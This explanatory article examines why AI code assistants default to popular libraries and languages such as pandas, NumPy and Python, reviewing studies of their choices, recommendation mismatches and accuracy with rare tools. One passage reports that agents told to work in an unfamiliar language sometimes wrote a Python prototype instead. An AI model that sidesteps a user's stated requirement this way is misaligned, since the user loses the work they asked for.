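# Why code assistants default to popular libraries and frameworks

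## How a code assistant comes to choose a library

AI code assistants write software from descriptions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. People who ask an assistant for a web server or a data analysis often don't specify which libraries, or existing tools, the code should build on, so the assistant chooses them, usually from a short list of familiar names. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks. No model used more than 39 different libraries, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads each as of July 2025.

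### What an import line decides

When a user asks for a script that reads a large table and sums a column, a typical answer in Python begins with `import pandas as pd`. Pandas is a library, which is reusable code that a program imports. Its developers publish it as a package on a registry, a public store from which anyone can install packages by name. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. Pandas is now a dependency of the script, which will not run on a machine without it. Larger projects list their dependencies in a manifest, a file such as `requirements.txt` for Python or `package.json` for npm, and most of the listed packages have dependencies of their own. A framework is a library that sets the structure of a whole application, as Django does for websites and React does for what users see in the browser. Replacing a framework can mean rewriting much of the application.

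The script could instead use Python's built-in `csv` module to read the file a line at a time and keep a running total, which takes hardly any memory and requires no installation. Pandas normally loads the whole table. The pandas guide *Scaling to large datasets* calls work on tables larger than memory "somewhat tricky", and adds that even a table filling a good part of memory becomes unwieldy because some operations make intermediate copies. It suggests loading only the columns needed, which takes about a tenth of the memory in its example. It also suggests reading the table in chunks, which suits a sum because the chunk totals can be added together, or switching to another library such as Dask, which has a similar interface and splits the table into parts. An earlier edition of the guide first advised readers to consider not using pandas at all, and named the database PostgreSQL as an alternative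 for very large data.

So the first line of the script is a design decision that affects memory use and what the user must install, and the user may not notice it. That line doesn't fully determine memory use, since pandas with a chunk size can get through a file that crashes the obvious one-line version. A one-sentence request leaves the assistant to answer all the questions that *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) lists for an engineer at this point: whether to use an outside library at all, which package, which version, and whether something already in the project would do.

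### How the model arrives at a name

A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces of text that average about 3.5 English characters in Claude's case, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats. Suppose, for illustration, that each library name is a single token and that after `import` a model gives pandas 70%, `csv` 20%, and Polars, a newer alternative to pandas, 10%. The name drawn becomes part of the text used for every later prediction, so a script that starts by importing pandas goes on to use it. This procedure doesn't require the model to compare the three libraries.

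The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. If that text includes many table-reading scripts that open with pandas, pandas becomes a likely continuation. A model at this stage only continues documents. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of one model that receive the same request for help with an overwhelming workload. The version with only pretraining continues the text of the request, because it hasn't been trained to treat the prompt as one side of a conversation. Post-training teaches the model to do this through worked examples, human ratings of competing answers, or automatic rewards for results such as a passed test. It can also change which libraries the model prefers, and may turn a moderate preference into a near-certain one.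 Developers disclose little about either stage, so it is hard to trace a given preference to its origin.

Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The standard method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the invented figures above unchanged. At 0.5 pandas rises to about 91%, and at 1.5 it falls to about 59%. A higher temperature makes the rarer names more likely but never changes the order of the options. If one option has nearly all the probability, the effect may be too small to see. Twist and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-Coder for a trading platform at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5, without naming a programming language, and every response used Python. Some users can no longer adjust the temperature, because Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's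 *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users cannot turn this off in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. These models can choose a library while reasoning, and may at least name the alternatives there. Twist and colleagues tested eight models from 2022 to 2024, none of which reasons this way unless the prompt asks for it.

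The other development is the coding agent. A chat model answers once, and the user decides whether to install pandas and run the script. An agent reads the project, edits files, runs commands and installs packages on its own. It may find Polars in the manifest and use that, or run the script on the real table, hit a memory error and try something else. Amplifying, which publishes benchmarks of AI tools, writes, "The tool it picks is the tool that ships." Sometimes the agent picks no existing tool. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), Amplifying's study of one such agent, describes how Claude Code answered a request for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off for some users) by writing its own system, where a developer might have expected a commercial service such as LaunchDarkly. An agent's habits therefore matter more than a chat model's, and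 evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Three meanings of "popular"

A "popular" library can mean at least three things. The library may appear often in the text and code a model learned from, have many downloads today, or be gaining users fast. Only the first can shape the probabilities a model learns in pretraining. Outsiders usually cannot observe it because developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers rely on what they can count instead.

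Different measures of popularity rank packages differently. Zerouali, Mens and colleagues (2019), in *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics*, gathered nine measures for 175,774 npm packages, including downloads, the number of other packages that depend on each one, and the stars that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects that interest them. They compared the top 1,000 packages on each of six measures. Only 51 packages made all six lists, and no two of the six measures had a rank correlation above 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order. Downloads are also easy to inflate. In 2016 somebody wrote a program that generated spam packages with huge numbers of dependencies, which raised the figures for every package listed as a dependency.

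Twist and colleagues used the growth of GitHub stars to find rising libraries that the models neglect. Polars, which appeared in 2020, was gaining stars twice as fast as pandas, which dates from 2010, yet the models used pandas in 58% of the benchmark tasks and Polars in none. Timing explains part of that gap. The star counts run to December 2024, but the training data of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the earliest cut-off, stopped in September 2021, when Polars was about a year old, so that model could not have learned from the later growth. Timing explains less for the two Claude models in the study, whose data ran to July 2024. Stars also record interest more than use, and Twist and colleagues acknowledge that downloads or counts of dependent projects would give a fuller picture.

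### Ways to call a choice worse

A library that is common in training data may still be the best one for the job, so researchers need a standard for judging how well a library fits the task before they can criticise a model's choice. Singla and colleagues point out that dependency choices rarely have a single correct answer. Researchers have still used several standards, and much of their disagreement about how badly models choose comes from using different ones.

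The most convenient comparison is with a benchmark's reference solutions, because it is easy to count the imports they lack. Each task in BigCodeBench, the collection from which Twist and colleagues drew their 525 tasks, comes with one. Depending on the model, the reference solution did not use NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, in 35 to 45% of the tasks for which the model imported it. But a reference solution is only one working answer, and a different one may be just as good. The prompt also told the models to "import and use at least one external library", which ruled out using only Python's built-in modules even where they were enough, as in a task that asks for lists of random integers and the mean of each list. Twist and colleagues repeated the test on two models with softer wording. The same few libraries remained the most used, and their use dropped clearly only when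 the prompt told the models to keep to the standard library unless strictly necessary. The instruction therefore does not explain the preference, though the doubt about reference solutions remains.

A choice can also conflict with a requirement the user stated. When Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code of a "low-latency trading platform", seven of the eight models mostly wrote Python, which generally runs slower than compiled languages such as C++. A conflict with the user's own words is more persuasive evidence of a poor choice than a departure from somebody's reference solution, and although this example concerns a language, the same standard applies to libraries. But nobody ran the programs to test the delay, and a team could reasonably write a first draft in Python and rewrite it later. The researchers also picked the five projects in this test because Python suits them badly,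 so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

The same study also compared the models' code with their own advice, so the researchers didn't have to decide which language was right. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for each of the five projects, then compared its top choice with the language it used most. The two differed in 33 of 40 cases, or 83%. GPT-4o-mini ranked C++ first and Python fifth for the trading platform, but wrote Python in all 100 of its responses. This mismatch doesn't show whether the advice or the code was wrong. A model may reasonably recommend the best language for an ideal system but write initial code in one that is easier to run. The mismatch also shrank when the researchers told two of the models to reason about the language before coding, so the figure may well be lower for models that reason by default.

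Security records come closest to an outside test. Singla and colleagues checked the package versions in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, against the vulnerabilities already public when each request was opened. Coding agents chose a vulnerable version in 2.46% of the dependencies they added or updated, and humans in 1.64%. The researchers do not know whether the two groups were doing the same kind of work, and they present the human figure only as context. A published flaw may also be in a part of the package that the program never calls, and a package may have a clean record only because nobody has inspected it. The measure also covers only versions, and a safe release of pandas may still be the wrong tool for summing a column. A version's age alone is an even weaker sign, since teams sometimes keep an old version because the new one would break their code.

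### The case for the familiar tool

Human programmers also rely on popularity. In *A Qualitative Study on the Implementation Design Decisions of Developers* (2023), the reasons developers gave for their choices included community support, the number of users, documentation and ease of maintenance. One chose PHP because more of the developers knew its framework than knew the Python frameworks.

*Choose Boring Technology*, a talk by McKinley, an engineer who worked at the online marketplace Etsy, makes the best-known version of the argument. By "boring" McKinley means well understood, so that a team can list the main ways the tool will fail. New software has more undiscovered faults. It is also easy to install but hard to maintain, so McKinley recommends that a team choose a few tools that together cover all its problems, even if none is the best for any single job. The main example is Etsy's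 activity feed. The database Redis suited the feature better, but Etsy did not run Redis, so the team did extra work to build the feed on Memcached, which Etsy did run. Use of the feed later grew by a factor of 20 without further work from the team, because other people were already maintaining the shared systems it relied on.

McKinley's model gives each team a few "innovation tokens" to spend on novel tools. Glyph (2024), in *against innovation tokens*, objects that this takes for granted that everyone knows which technologies are innovative and that those are inherently burdensome. The argument is also difficult to apply to code assistants. By a familiar tool, McKinley means one that a particular team already runs, and the team should first ask how to solve the problem without adding anything new. A chat model without access to the project can offer only what is familiar to programmers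 in general, such as pandas, which would be a new addition for a team that has standardised on Polars.

*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that teams choosing a technology consider how well language models write code with it, alongside the usual criteria of function, quality and cost. A team that expects an assistant to maintain its software would then have some reason to prefer a library that the assistant handles well, even over one that its engineers like better.

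## Controlled tests of which libraries and languages models choose

In a controlled test of defaults, researchers repeatedly give a model a task that names no tool and count the tools in its answers. Twist and colleagues ran the fullest such test, covering both libraries and programming languages. They published the final version in July 2026, but the eight models they tested date from late 2022 to late 2024, so the results describe models several generations old. Two came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). The other four were Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM, which anyone can download.

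Each prompt went to the model in a new session, with default settings and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds before the user's words). A script then collected the import lines from the answers. This shows which libraries a model chooses when given only the task. A commercial assistant usually has a system prompt and often the user's files as well, and either could change the choice.

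### Libraries in short tasks

BigCodeBench contains 1,140 Python tasks in seven areas, from computation and charts to networks and cryptography. The reference solutions to 813 of them use an external library, one that does not come with Python. Twist and colleagues removed tasks whose descriptions mention a library used in the reference solution, which left 525. They had each model answer every task three times and counted a library as used for a task if any of the answers imported it.

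NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which draws charts, were the top three libraries for all eight models. Each model imported between 32 and 39 distinct libraries across the 525 tasks, which Twist and colleagues see as a lack of diversity. But the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34 libraries in total, so these counts may reflect the benchmark more than the models. Looking at which libraries the models used for which tasks is more informative.

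The reference solution does not use NumPy in 305 tasks, and at least one model imported NumPy in 192 of those. That count pools 24 answers per task. Individual models imported NumPy in between 76 (DeepSeek-LLM) and 165 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the 305 tasks. The 58% figure for pandas must also be pooled across models, because no single model used pandas in more than 49% of the tasks. The table gives the range across the eight models for the libraries they used most, with percentages calculated from the counts that Twist and colleagues report.

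| Library | Tasks whose reference solution uses it | Other tasks in which a model imported it | Those other tasks as a share of all tasks in which the model imported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 232 | 43–61 | 19–24% |
| NumPy | 220 | 76–165 | 35–45% |
| Matplotlib | 216 | 44–64 | 18–23% |
| scikit-learn | 98 | 4–7 | 4–8% |
| SciPy | 62 | 6–22 | 14–34% |
| Seaborn | 43 | 3–28 | 12–49% |
| Requests | 25 | 2–5 | 7–16% |
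| NLTK | 18 | 5–12 | 31–50% |

NumPy accounts for far more of these extra imports than any other library. As a share of each library's use, however, extra imports are at least as common for NLTK, a text-processing library, though on a small number of tasks, and much less common for pandas than for either. Extra imports therefore don't simply rise with a library's popularity. The kind of job a library does may matter more. NumPy can do small calculations, such as an average, that Python can do without it, while a program rarely needs scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, for anything incidental.

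The models also left NumPy out of many tasks where the reference solution includes it. DeepSeek-LLM did so in 90 of 220 such tasks. It imported NumPy in 206 tasks overall, slightly fewer than the reference solutions do, while Claude 3.5 Haiku imported it in 371. These totals suggest that Haiku overuses NumPy, but not that DeepSeek-LLM does.

The prompt's requirement to use an external library does not explain these habits, at least in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, the only two of the eight models that Twist and colleagues retested with other wordings. Dropping the requirement sometimes increased the use of the most common libraries. When the prompt discouraged external libraries, any the models still used came from the same small group. The wording therefore had much more effect on how often these two models used an external library than on which one they picked.

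Tests using real programmers' questions gave similar results. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) put questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to six models. The models' code imported 87 distinct dependencies: 47 external libraries, 36 modules that come with Python, and four that the researchers could not identify. Depending on the model, 52 to 59% of imports were external. Forty-seven external libraries is again a small number, though here too the questions limit which libraries would be useful.

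### Established libraries and their rivals

Twist and colleagues also asked the models for "the initial python code" of five projects: a database, a neural network, a distributed computing project, a web scraper and a web server. Each model answered each request 100 times. These requests leave more room for choice than a benchmark task, and a well-known directory of Python libraries lists several candidates for each.

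On some tasks, the models nearly always chose the same libraries. Every model used SQLAlchemy, which connects Python programs to databases, in at least 99% of its database answers. Every web scraper used Requests to fetch pages and BeautifulSoup to extract their contents. For the neural network, two models had strong but different defaults. GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch in all of its answers.

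Besides comparing pandas with Polars, the researchers compared established libraries with faster-rising rivals in three other areas. Among charting libraries, Matplotlib appeared in 57% of the benchmark tasks, Seaborn in 17%, and Plotly in only one task. Plotly dates from 2013, a year after Seaborn, so unlike Polars it was not too new for any of the models.

For the web server, Flask (2010) appeared in 88% of answers and FastAPI (2018) in 9%. Of the 73 answers that used FastAPI, 71 came from the two Claude models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it more often than Flask (48% to 39%). The Claude models also had the most recent training data, up to July 2024, which may explain why they used the newer framework more. But Mistral-7B, whose listed cut-off is only two months earlier, used Flask every time. The eight models also differ in size, maker and training, so this comparison can't isolate the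 effect of the cut-off date.

The distributed computing project fits the idea of a bias towards popular tools least well. Dask, Ray and Celery can all spread work over several processors or machines. Dask appeared in 52% of answers, Ray in 16% and Celery in 0.4%. Yet Ray and Celery both have more GitHub stars, the study's own measure of popularity, and are gaining them faster than Dask. Celery, which dates from 2009, is also six years older than Dask. Most of the answers that used Ray came from one model, Qwen-2.5-Coder, which chose it every time.

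These comparisons show that a model keeps choosing one library when others exist, but not that the user loses anything by it. Stars measure attention, and nobody ran the same project with Flask and FastAPI, or with Dask and Ray, to see which worked better. A request for "a distributed computing project" also includes too little detail about the work for any library to be the right answer.

The evidence of overuse in these projects varies in strength. Mistral-7B imported NumPy in every distributed computing answer, which is a clear pattern. Twist and colleagues also mention that Qwen-2.5-Coder imported TensorFlow for the database project, but it did so in only one of 100 answers. The script also made some mistakes. It listed `models` as a library in 96% of Llama's database answers, but `models` is almost certainly another file in the same project.

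### Programming languages

A model's choice of language limits its choice of libraries, since a Rust program cannot simply import pandas. To test which languages models choose, Twist and colleagues took up to 200 tasks from each of six collections and removed any that named a language. Python appeared in answers to 90 to 97% of the tasks, depending on the model.

That range is less surprising for two of the six collections, including CoNaLa, because their reference solutions are only in Python. CodeContests is a fairer test because its competition problems have published solutions in C++, Java and Python. Every model still used Python for at least 94% of those problems.

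On AixBench, Python's share fell to between 39 and 78%, and both Claude models used Java more often than Python. The benchmark's descriptions come from comments in Java code, although the ones in the test did not mention Java. Quite faint hints, such as the way a Java programmer describes a function, are evidently enough to make models choose Python less often.

The researchers then chose five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, again collecting 100 answers per model for each project. Python is slower than compiled languages and gives the programmer less control over memory. It also has a lock that normally stops several threads from running Python code at once, which hampers a library meant to process tasks in parallel. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. None of the 4,000 answers used Rust, a compiled language that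 is fast and protects against memory errors.

The 23 cases are unevenly spread. Seven of the eight models used Python most often for the trading platform and for the parallel processing library, but only two did for the web server, where five mostly wrote JavaScript. For the command-line program for system-level work, four models mostly wrote C or C++, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet split its answers evenly between C and Python. These models could therefore choose another language when a project strongly suggested one. The words "low-latency" and "high performance" had much less effect than the type of program.

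One result also changed when the researchers repeated the test. In the main test, Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the parallel processing library in C++ in all 100 answers. In a later run at four temperatures, it used Python in 56 to 69% of answers. Temperature does not explain the difference, because the model's default temperature lies within the range of the later run, and Twist and colleagues offer no other explanation. Some of the other 100% figures may also change if the tests are repeated.

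The models were asked only for initial code, and their answers followed this request loosely. Almost half of Mistral-7B's answers about the trading platform contained no code. A first draft in Python matters most when a user who cannot judge the choice of language keeps building on it. Twist and colleagues say that novices and "vibe coders", who leave the technical decisions to the model, are the most likely to omit the language in their requests.

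### What models recommend and what they use

The same models' recommendations often differed from the choices they made in code. Using the ten project descriptions, Twist and colleagues asked each model to list the best libraries or languages in order, and averaged the ranks over three answers. They compared this list with a ranking of what the model had used in its code.

They compared the lists using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether each pair of items appears in the same order in both lists. Suppose a model recommends FastAPI, Flask, Django and Tornado, in that order, but uses Flask most, followed by FastAPI, Django and Tornado. The lists agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, FastAPI and Flask, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical lists score 1, reversed lists score −1, and unrelated lists score around 0.

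The study used a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here C is the number of pairs on which the lists agree, D is the number on which they disagree, and N is the total number of pairs. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second lists. Ties are common because a model may recommend a dozen languages but use only three, which leaves the other nine tied for last.

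For the high-performance web server, for example, GPT-4o-mini recommended 12 languages, ranking Go first, Rust second, JavaScript third and Python eighth. But its code used JavaScript in 73% of answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. The two rankings agree on 22 pairs of languages, disagree on eight and tie on 36. This gives a tau-b of about 0.3, which is too low to rule out chance with only 12 languages. Even that correlation overstates how closely the code followed the advice, because nine of the 22 agreeing pairs only show Go ranking above languages that the model never used.

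For languages, none of the 40 combinations gave a statistically significant tau. For libraries, nine did, with values from 0.41 to 0.73. Twist and colleagues conclude that a model's recommendations only weakly predict what it uses in its code.

For libraries, that conclusion is too strong. All eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first for the database project and then used it almost every time, yet none of those eight correlations is significant. This is because tau-b is low when most of the recommended libraries go unused. If a model recommends ten libraries and uses only the first, its use matches its top recommendation exactly, but the other nine tie and tau-b is only 0.45. Comparing top choices is more informative. In the database, web scraper and web server projects, the library a model recommended first was also its most used, or tied for most used, in 23 of 24 cases. The exception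 was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which recommended FastAPI and mostly used Flask.

In the other two library projects, the library a model recommended matched the one it used in only about half the cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended TensorFlow for the neural network but used PyTorch every time. Qwen-2.5-Coder recommended Dask for distributed computing but always used Ray.

For languages, by contrast, the top recommendation matched the most used language in only 7 of 40 cases. No model ranked Python first for any of the five projects.

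| Project | Languages ranked first (number of models) | Models that used Python most | Models that used their top recommendation most |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance web server | Go (3), Rust (3), C++ (2) | 2 | 0 |
| Cross-platform graphical application | JavaScript (4), Dart (2), Java (1), C# (1) | 4 | 2 |
| Low-latency trading platform | C++ (7), Rust (1) | 7 | 0 |
| Parallel task processing library | C++ (6), Rust (2) | 7 | 1 |
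| System-level command-line program | C (8) | 3 | 4 |

*Mistral-7B named C and C++ together. The table counts its answer as C++ for the web server and as C for the system-level program.*

Rust is the clearest example. It came first in six of the 40 lists of advice but appeared in none of the code. These models had evidently learned that programmers recommend Rust for such work, but this did not affect the code they wrote.

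The contrast between libraries and languages is due in large part to which projects the researchers chose. Sensible advice for the language projects would rule out Python, so a model that habitually chose Python was bound to contradict it. The library projects were not set up this way, and the usual library is often a reasonable choice for them. The one match for the parallel processing library is doubtful because it depends on the Qwen-2.5-Coder result that changed in the later run.

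A related gap persists in newer models. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on coding style. Each model first chose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two pieces of code that matched them. The models often chose one description but then picked the code that matched the other.

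High agreement did not guarantee a real preference either. Qwen3-8B's two choices agreed in 90% of cases, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it kept picking whichever option was in the same position. Twist and colleagues avoided that problem by letting the models produce their own lists. The newer study is also less relevant to defaults, because its models judged finished code instead of writing their own.

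### Everyday prompts and newer models

Tests that leave the language unspecified show how strong a model's default is, but not how often that default determines the language in real use. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) examined real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Python appeared in 22,949 of the 82,843 conversations that contained code, or 28%, compared with 90 to 97% in the tests by Twist and colleagues. It was still the most common language, well ahead of Java, which appeared in 7,228. The study does not separate users who named a language or pasted in their own code from those who left the choice open, but its figures suggest that something in the conversation often determines the language before the default can.

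The measured strength of a default also depends on where in the answer researchers look. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) examined next-token probabilities in ten open code models from older families, including Qwen2.5-Coder. The score was the total probability of tokens that would begin code in Rust, C# or PHP, minus the total for tokens that would begin Python. A score of −1 would mean that the model was certain to begin in Python.

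On ten plain instructions that named no language, the average score favoured Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and rival language. The preference was slight for CodeLlama-7B, at −0.01 against Rust, and much clearer for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at −0.39. These scores can be low even when the percentages in finished answers are high, because a model that opens with an ordinary sentence would score close to zero even if it always went on to write Python.

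On the same measure, however, prompts that ended with a Rust, C# or PHP label scored higher than prompts that ended with a Python label, by about 1.6 on average out of a possible 2. On pairs of existing programs, the difference was only about 0.01, because the next token there seldom reveals the language. Kumar and colleagues also found that the difference between labelled prompts was 12% larger, on average, in versions of the models that had undergone instruction tuning, a form of post-training. They interpret this as a stronger language preference, but it may only mean that the tuned models follow the label more closely.

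No one appears to have fully repeated the library and language tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Twist and colleagues think later models are unlikely to differ unless developers change how they train and evaluate them. But training and evaluation have both changed a good deal since 2024, with more reasoning before the answer and more training on long coding tasks. The languages programmers use have changed too. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* reports that TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most used language on GitHub.

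The partial evidence from coding agents is mixed. Ong and Vikati's agent sometimes wrote its own code where a familiar product was available, which a simple preference for popular tools would not predict. But the preference for Python has persisted in models newer than those Twist and colleagues tested. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) found that agents told to work in an unfamiliar language sometimes got around the difficulty by writing a prototype in Python.

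## Tests of whether models write better code with popular tools

Defaulting to familiar tools may be sensible if models make fewer mistakes with them. Researchers test this by naming different tools in the prompt for the same task and comparing how often the code works. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports a very large test of this kind. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer, and the paper warns that better AI support could make popular tools even more popular.

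### The same problems in nine languages

Gu and colleagues took 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise short algorithm puzzles, and asked five models to solve each one in nine languages. A script extracted the code from each of the 135,495 answers and submitted it to LeetCode, which tested it. The models had one attempt at each problem in each language and could not run their code first. The models date from July 2024 to June 2025, so all five are now well behind the best models.

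The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. It orders the languages by their number of GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, one of the popularity measures Gu and colleagues list.

| Language | GitHub projects | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 80 | 68 | 63 | 42 | 37 |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 76 | 64 | 64 | 46 | 39 |
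| Java | 125,000 | 79 | 69 | 66 | 45 | 33 |
| C++ | 85,000 | 79 | 69 | 64 | 42 | 30 |
| Go | 45,000 | 77 | 50 | 56 | 39 | 33 |
| C | 42,000 | 68 | 59 | 47 | 38 | 22 |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71 | 52 | 50 | 24 | 2 |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Racket | 450 | 21 | 17 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

Every model did far worse in Erlang and Racket than in Python. Among the other seven languages, popularity predicted performance much less well. Only one model did best in Python, and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better in Go than in JavaScript, which has almost four times as many projects. These results are a much stronger reason to prefer Python to Racket than to prefer Python to Go.

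In their summary figures, Gu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 did 44.8 points better on average in the first four languages and C than in the other four, but their results by language give a difference of 28 points.

The paper also compared results on easy, medium and hard problems to control for difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of the easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang. On hard problems it solved 59% and 5%, so the gap grew from 40 points to 55. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the gap between the same languages shrank from 77 points to 46, because its Python results fell sharply on hard problems and its Erlang results were already close to zero. The paper's statement that the gap reaches 58 to 95 points on hard problems cannot be right, since no model solved more than 59% of them in any language.

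Most of the failures in the two rare languages were compile errors, so the code could not run. Gemini-2.5-Flash's Erlang failed this way on 2,824 of the 3,011 problems. Gu and colleagues attribute this to too little Erlang in the training data, which is plausible, but the test itself may have caused some of the failures. The same model's answers failed to compile 744 times in C++ and 739 times in Java, and crashed 726 times in Python and 781 times in JavaScript. Such similar counts suggest a shared cause, perhaps answers that did not use the function names LeetCode expects. Such a fault could affect some languages more than others.

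A model may also do well in Python partly because it has already seen the answers. Gu and colleagues describe their 3,011 problems as new in 2025, but a set that large must include many older ones, and programmers have published solutions to those mostly in the popular languages. Having seen those solutions would not help a model with a user's own project.

### Complete applications

The second part of the study is closer to everyday work. Gu and colleagues chose 17 ordinary applications, such as a library catalogue and a cinema booking system, and had coding assistants build each with six different stacks, or combinations of tools for the user interface, the server and the database. The assistants were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude 4 Sonnet, and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5. The experimenter wrote no code and gave no advice, but pasted each error message back into the chat until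 the application worked or reached the limit on attempts.

The assistants completed most of the applications with Vue and Spring Boot, React and Express, or Django, often within one to three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or SolidJS and Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. This result matters more to the argument about defaults than the LeetCode result does, because the assistants did worse with the less common stacks even though they could respond to errors.

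The stacks differ in more than popularity, though. FastAPI has more GitHub stars than Django or Spring Boot, by the paper's count. Actix uses Rust, whose compiler rejects many programs that would run in other languages. The prompts also gave the Django stack an advantage, since they let the assistant pick the JavaScript framework for the user interface but prescribed one for the other five stacks.

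In a smaller experiment, Gu and colleagues compared three stacks on eight specialised tasks, such as a chat server. They report that mainstream stacks needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche stacks needed five to ten. They identify the mainstream stack as option A, but in their published prompts, option A is Rust for one task and Elixir, a much rarer language, for another, so it is unclear what the comparison measures. They also conclude that the models favoured Python and JavaScript even where other tools suited the task, but the prompts specified which stack to use, so the results cannot show a preference.

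Web development benchmarks help separate the effect of popularity from other causes. *Web-Bench* (2025) gave six models the same tasks in four frameworks. React, the most popular, came first or tied for first with every model. But five of the six models did better with Svelte than with Angular, which has more GitHub stars, and *Web-Bench* attributes this to Angular's complicated syntax. Angular did worst in *DesignBench* (2025), where only 60 to 70% of the Angular pages compiled, while pages in plain HTML and CSS always did.

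*WebCompass* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On 180 tasks, all four models did best without a framework when they wrote or edited pages, though not when they repaired them. They consistently did worst with Vue. *WebCompass* attributes plain code's advantage to having fewer special rules to break. But plain HTML and JavaScript are also extremely common on the web, so models have probably seen a great deal of both, and that familiarity could also explain the results. Either way, the results give models some reason to use no framework.

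### Rare functions

Languages and frameworks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of frequency, but individual functions are easier to compare. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared functions from Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. An API is the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs, though researchers often use the word for a single function as well. Each of the 622 tasks was a short piece of Python that stopped just before a call to a function from one of the cloud services, and the model had to write the call.

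Jain and colleagues counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 94% of functions with more than 100 appearances, 79% of those with 11 to 100, and 39% of those with 10 or fewer. For StarCoder2-15B, the figures were 89%, 57% and 25%. The StarCoder2 results are particularly useful because the model was trained on The Stack v2, so the counts measure how common each function is in its training data directly, without a substitute such as downloads.

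The gap between common and rare functions was smaller in larger models. From the smallest to the largest DeepSeekCoder model, the share of valid calls rose from 79% to 90% for common functions and from 5% to 35% for rare ones. These results are more than two years old, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Rare functions may also be newer or harder to use than common ones, which could explain part of the gap, although Jain and colleagues chose a mixture of functions in each group to limit this. A call counted as valid if it named a real function and supplied acceptable arguments, even if it didn't do what the user wanted.

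Frequency of use predicted performance less well when researchers compared whole libraries. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on pandas and four less common Python libraries, including its rival Polars. About 5.3 million Python files on GitHub imported pandas, and 43,000 imported Polars. Without documentation, the models completed an average of 56% of the pandas tasks and 18% of the Polars tasks. They also completed 41% of the tasks for Ivy, a machine-learning library that even fewer files import. Models can often guess how to use Ivy because its functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a new library may be at less of a disadvantage if it resembles an established one.

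### Whether documentation closes the gap

Documentation helps, but how much depends on what it contains and whether the model receives the right page. When Chen and colleagues gave the models the top five documentation pages from a search, the average rose to 80% for pandas and 59% for Polars, and the gap between the two libraries fell from 38 points to 21. This is close to a best case, because the researchers built each task from a documentation example that was still on the page for the right function.

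They also tested 133 Ivy functions with pages whose example differed from the task. The right page still helped all the models, but four out of five did even better when the researchers deleted the example, which the models had been copying where it did not apply.

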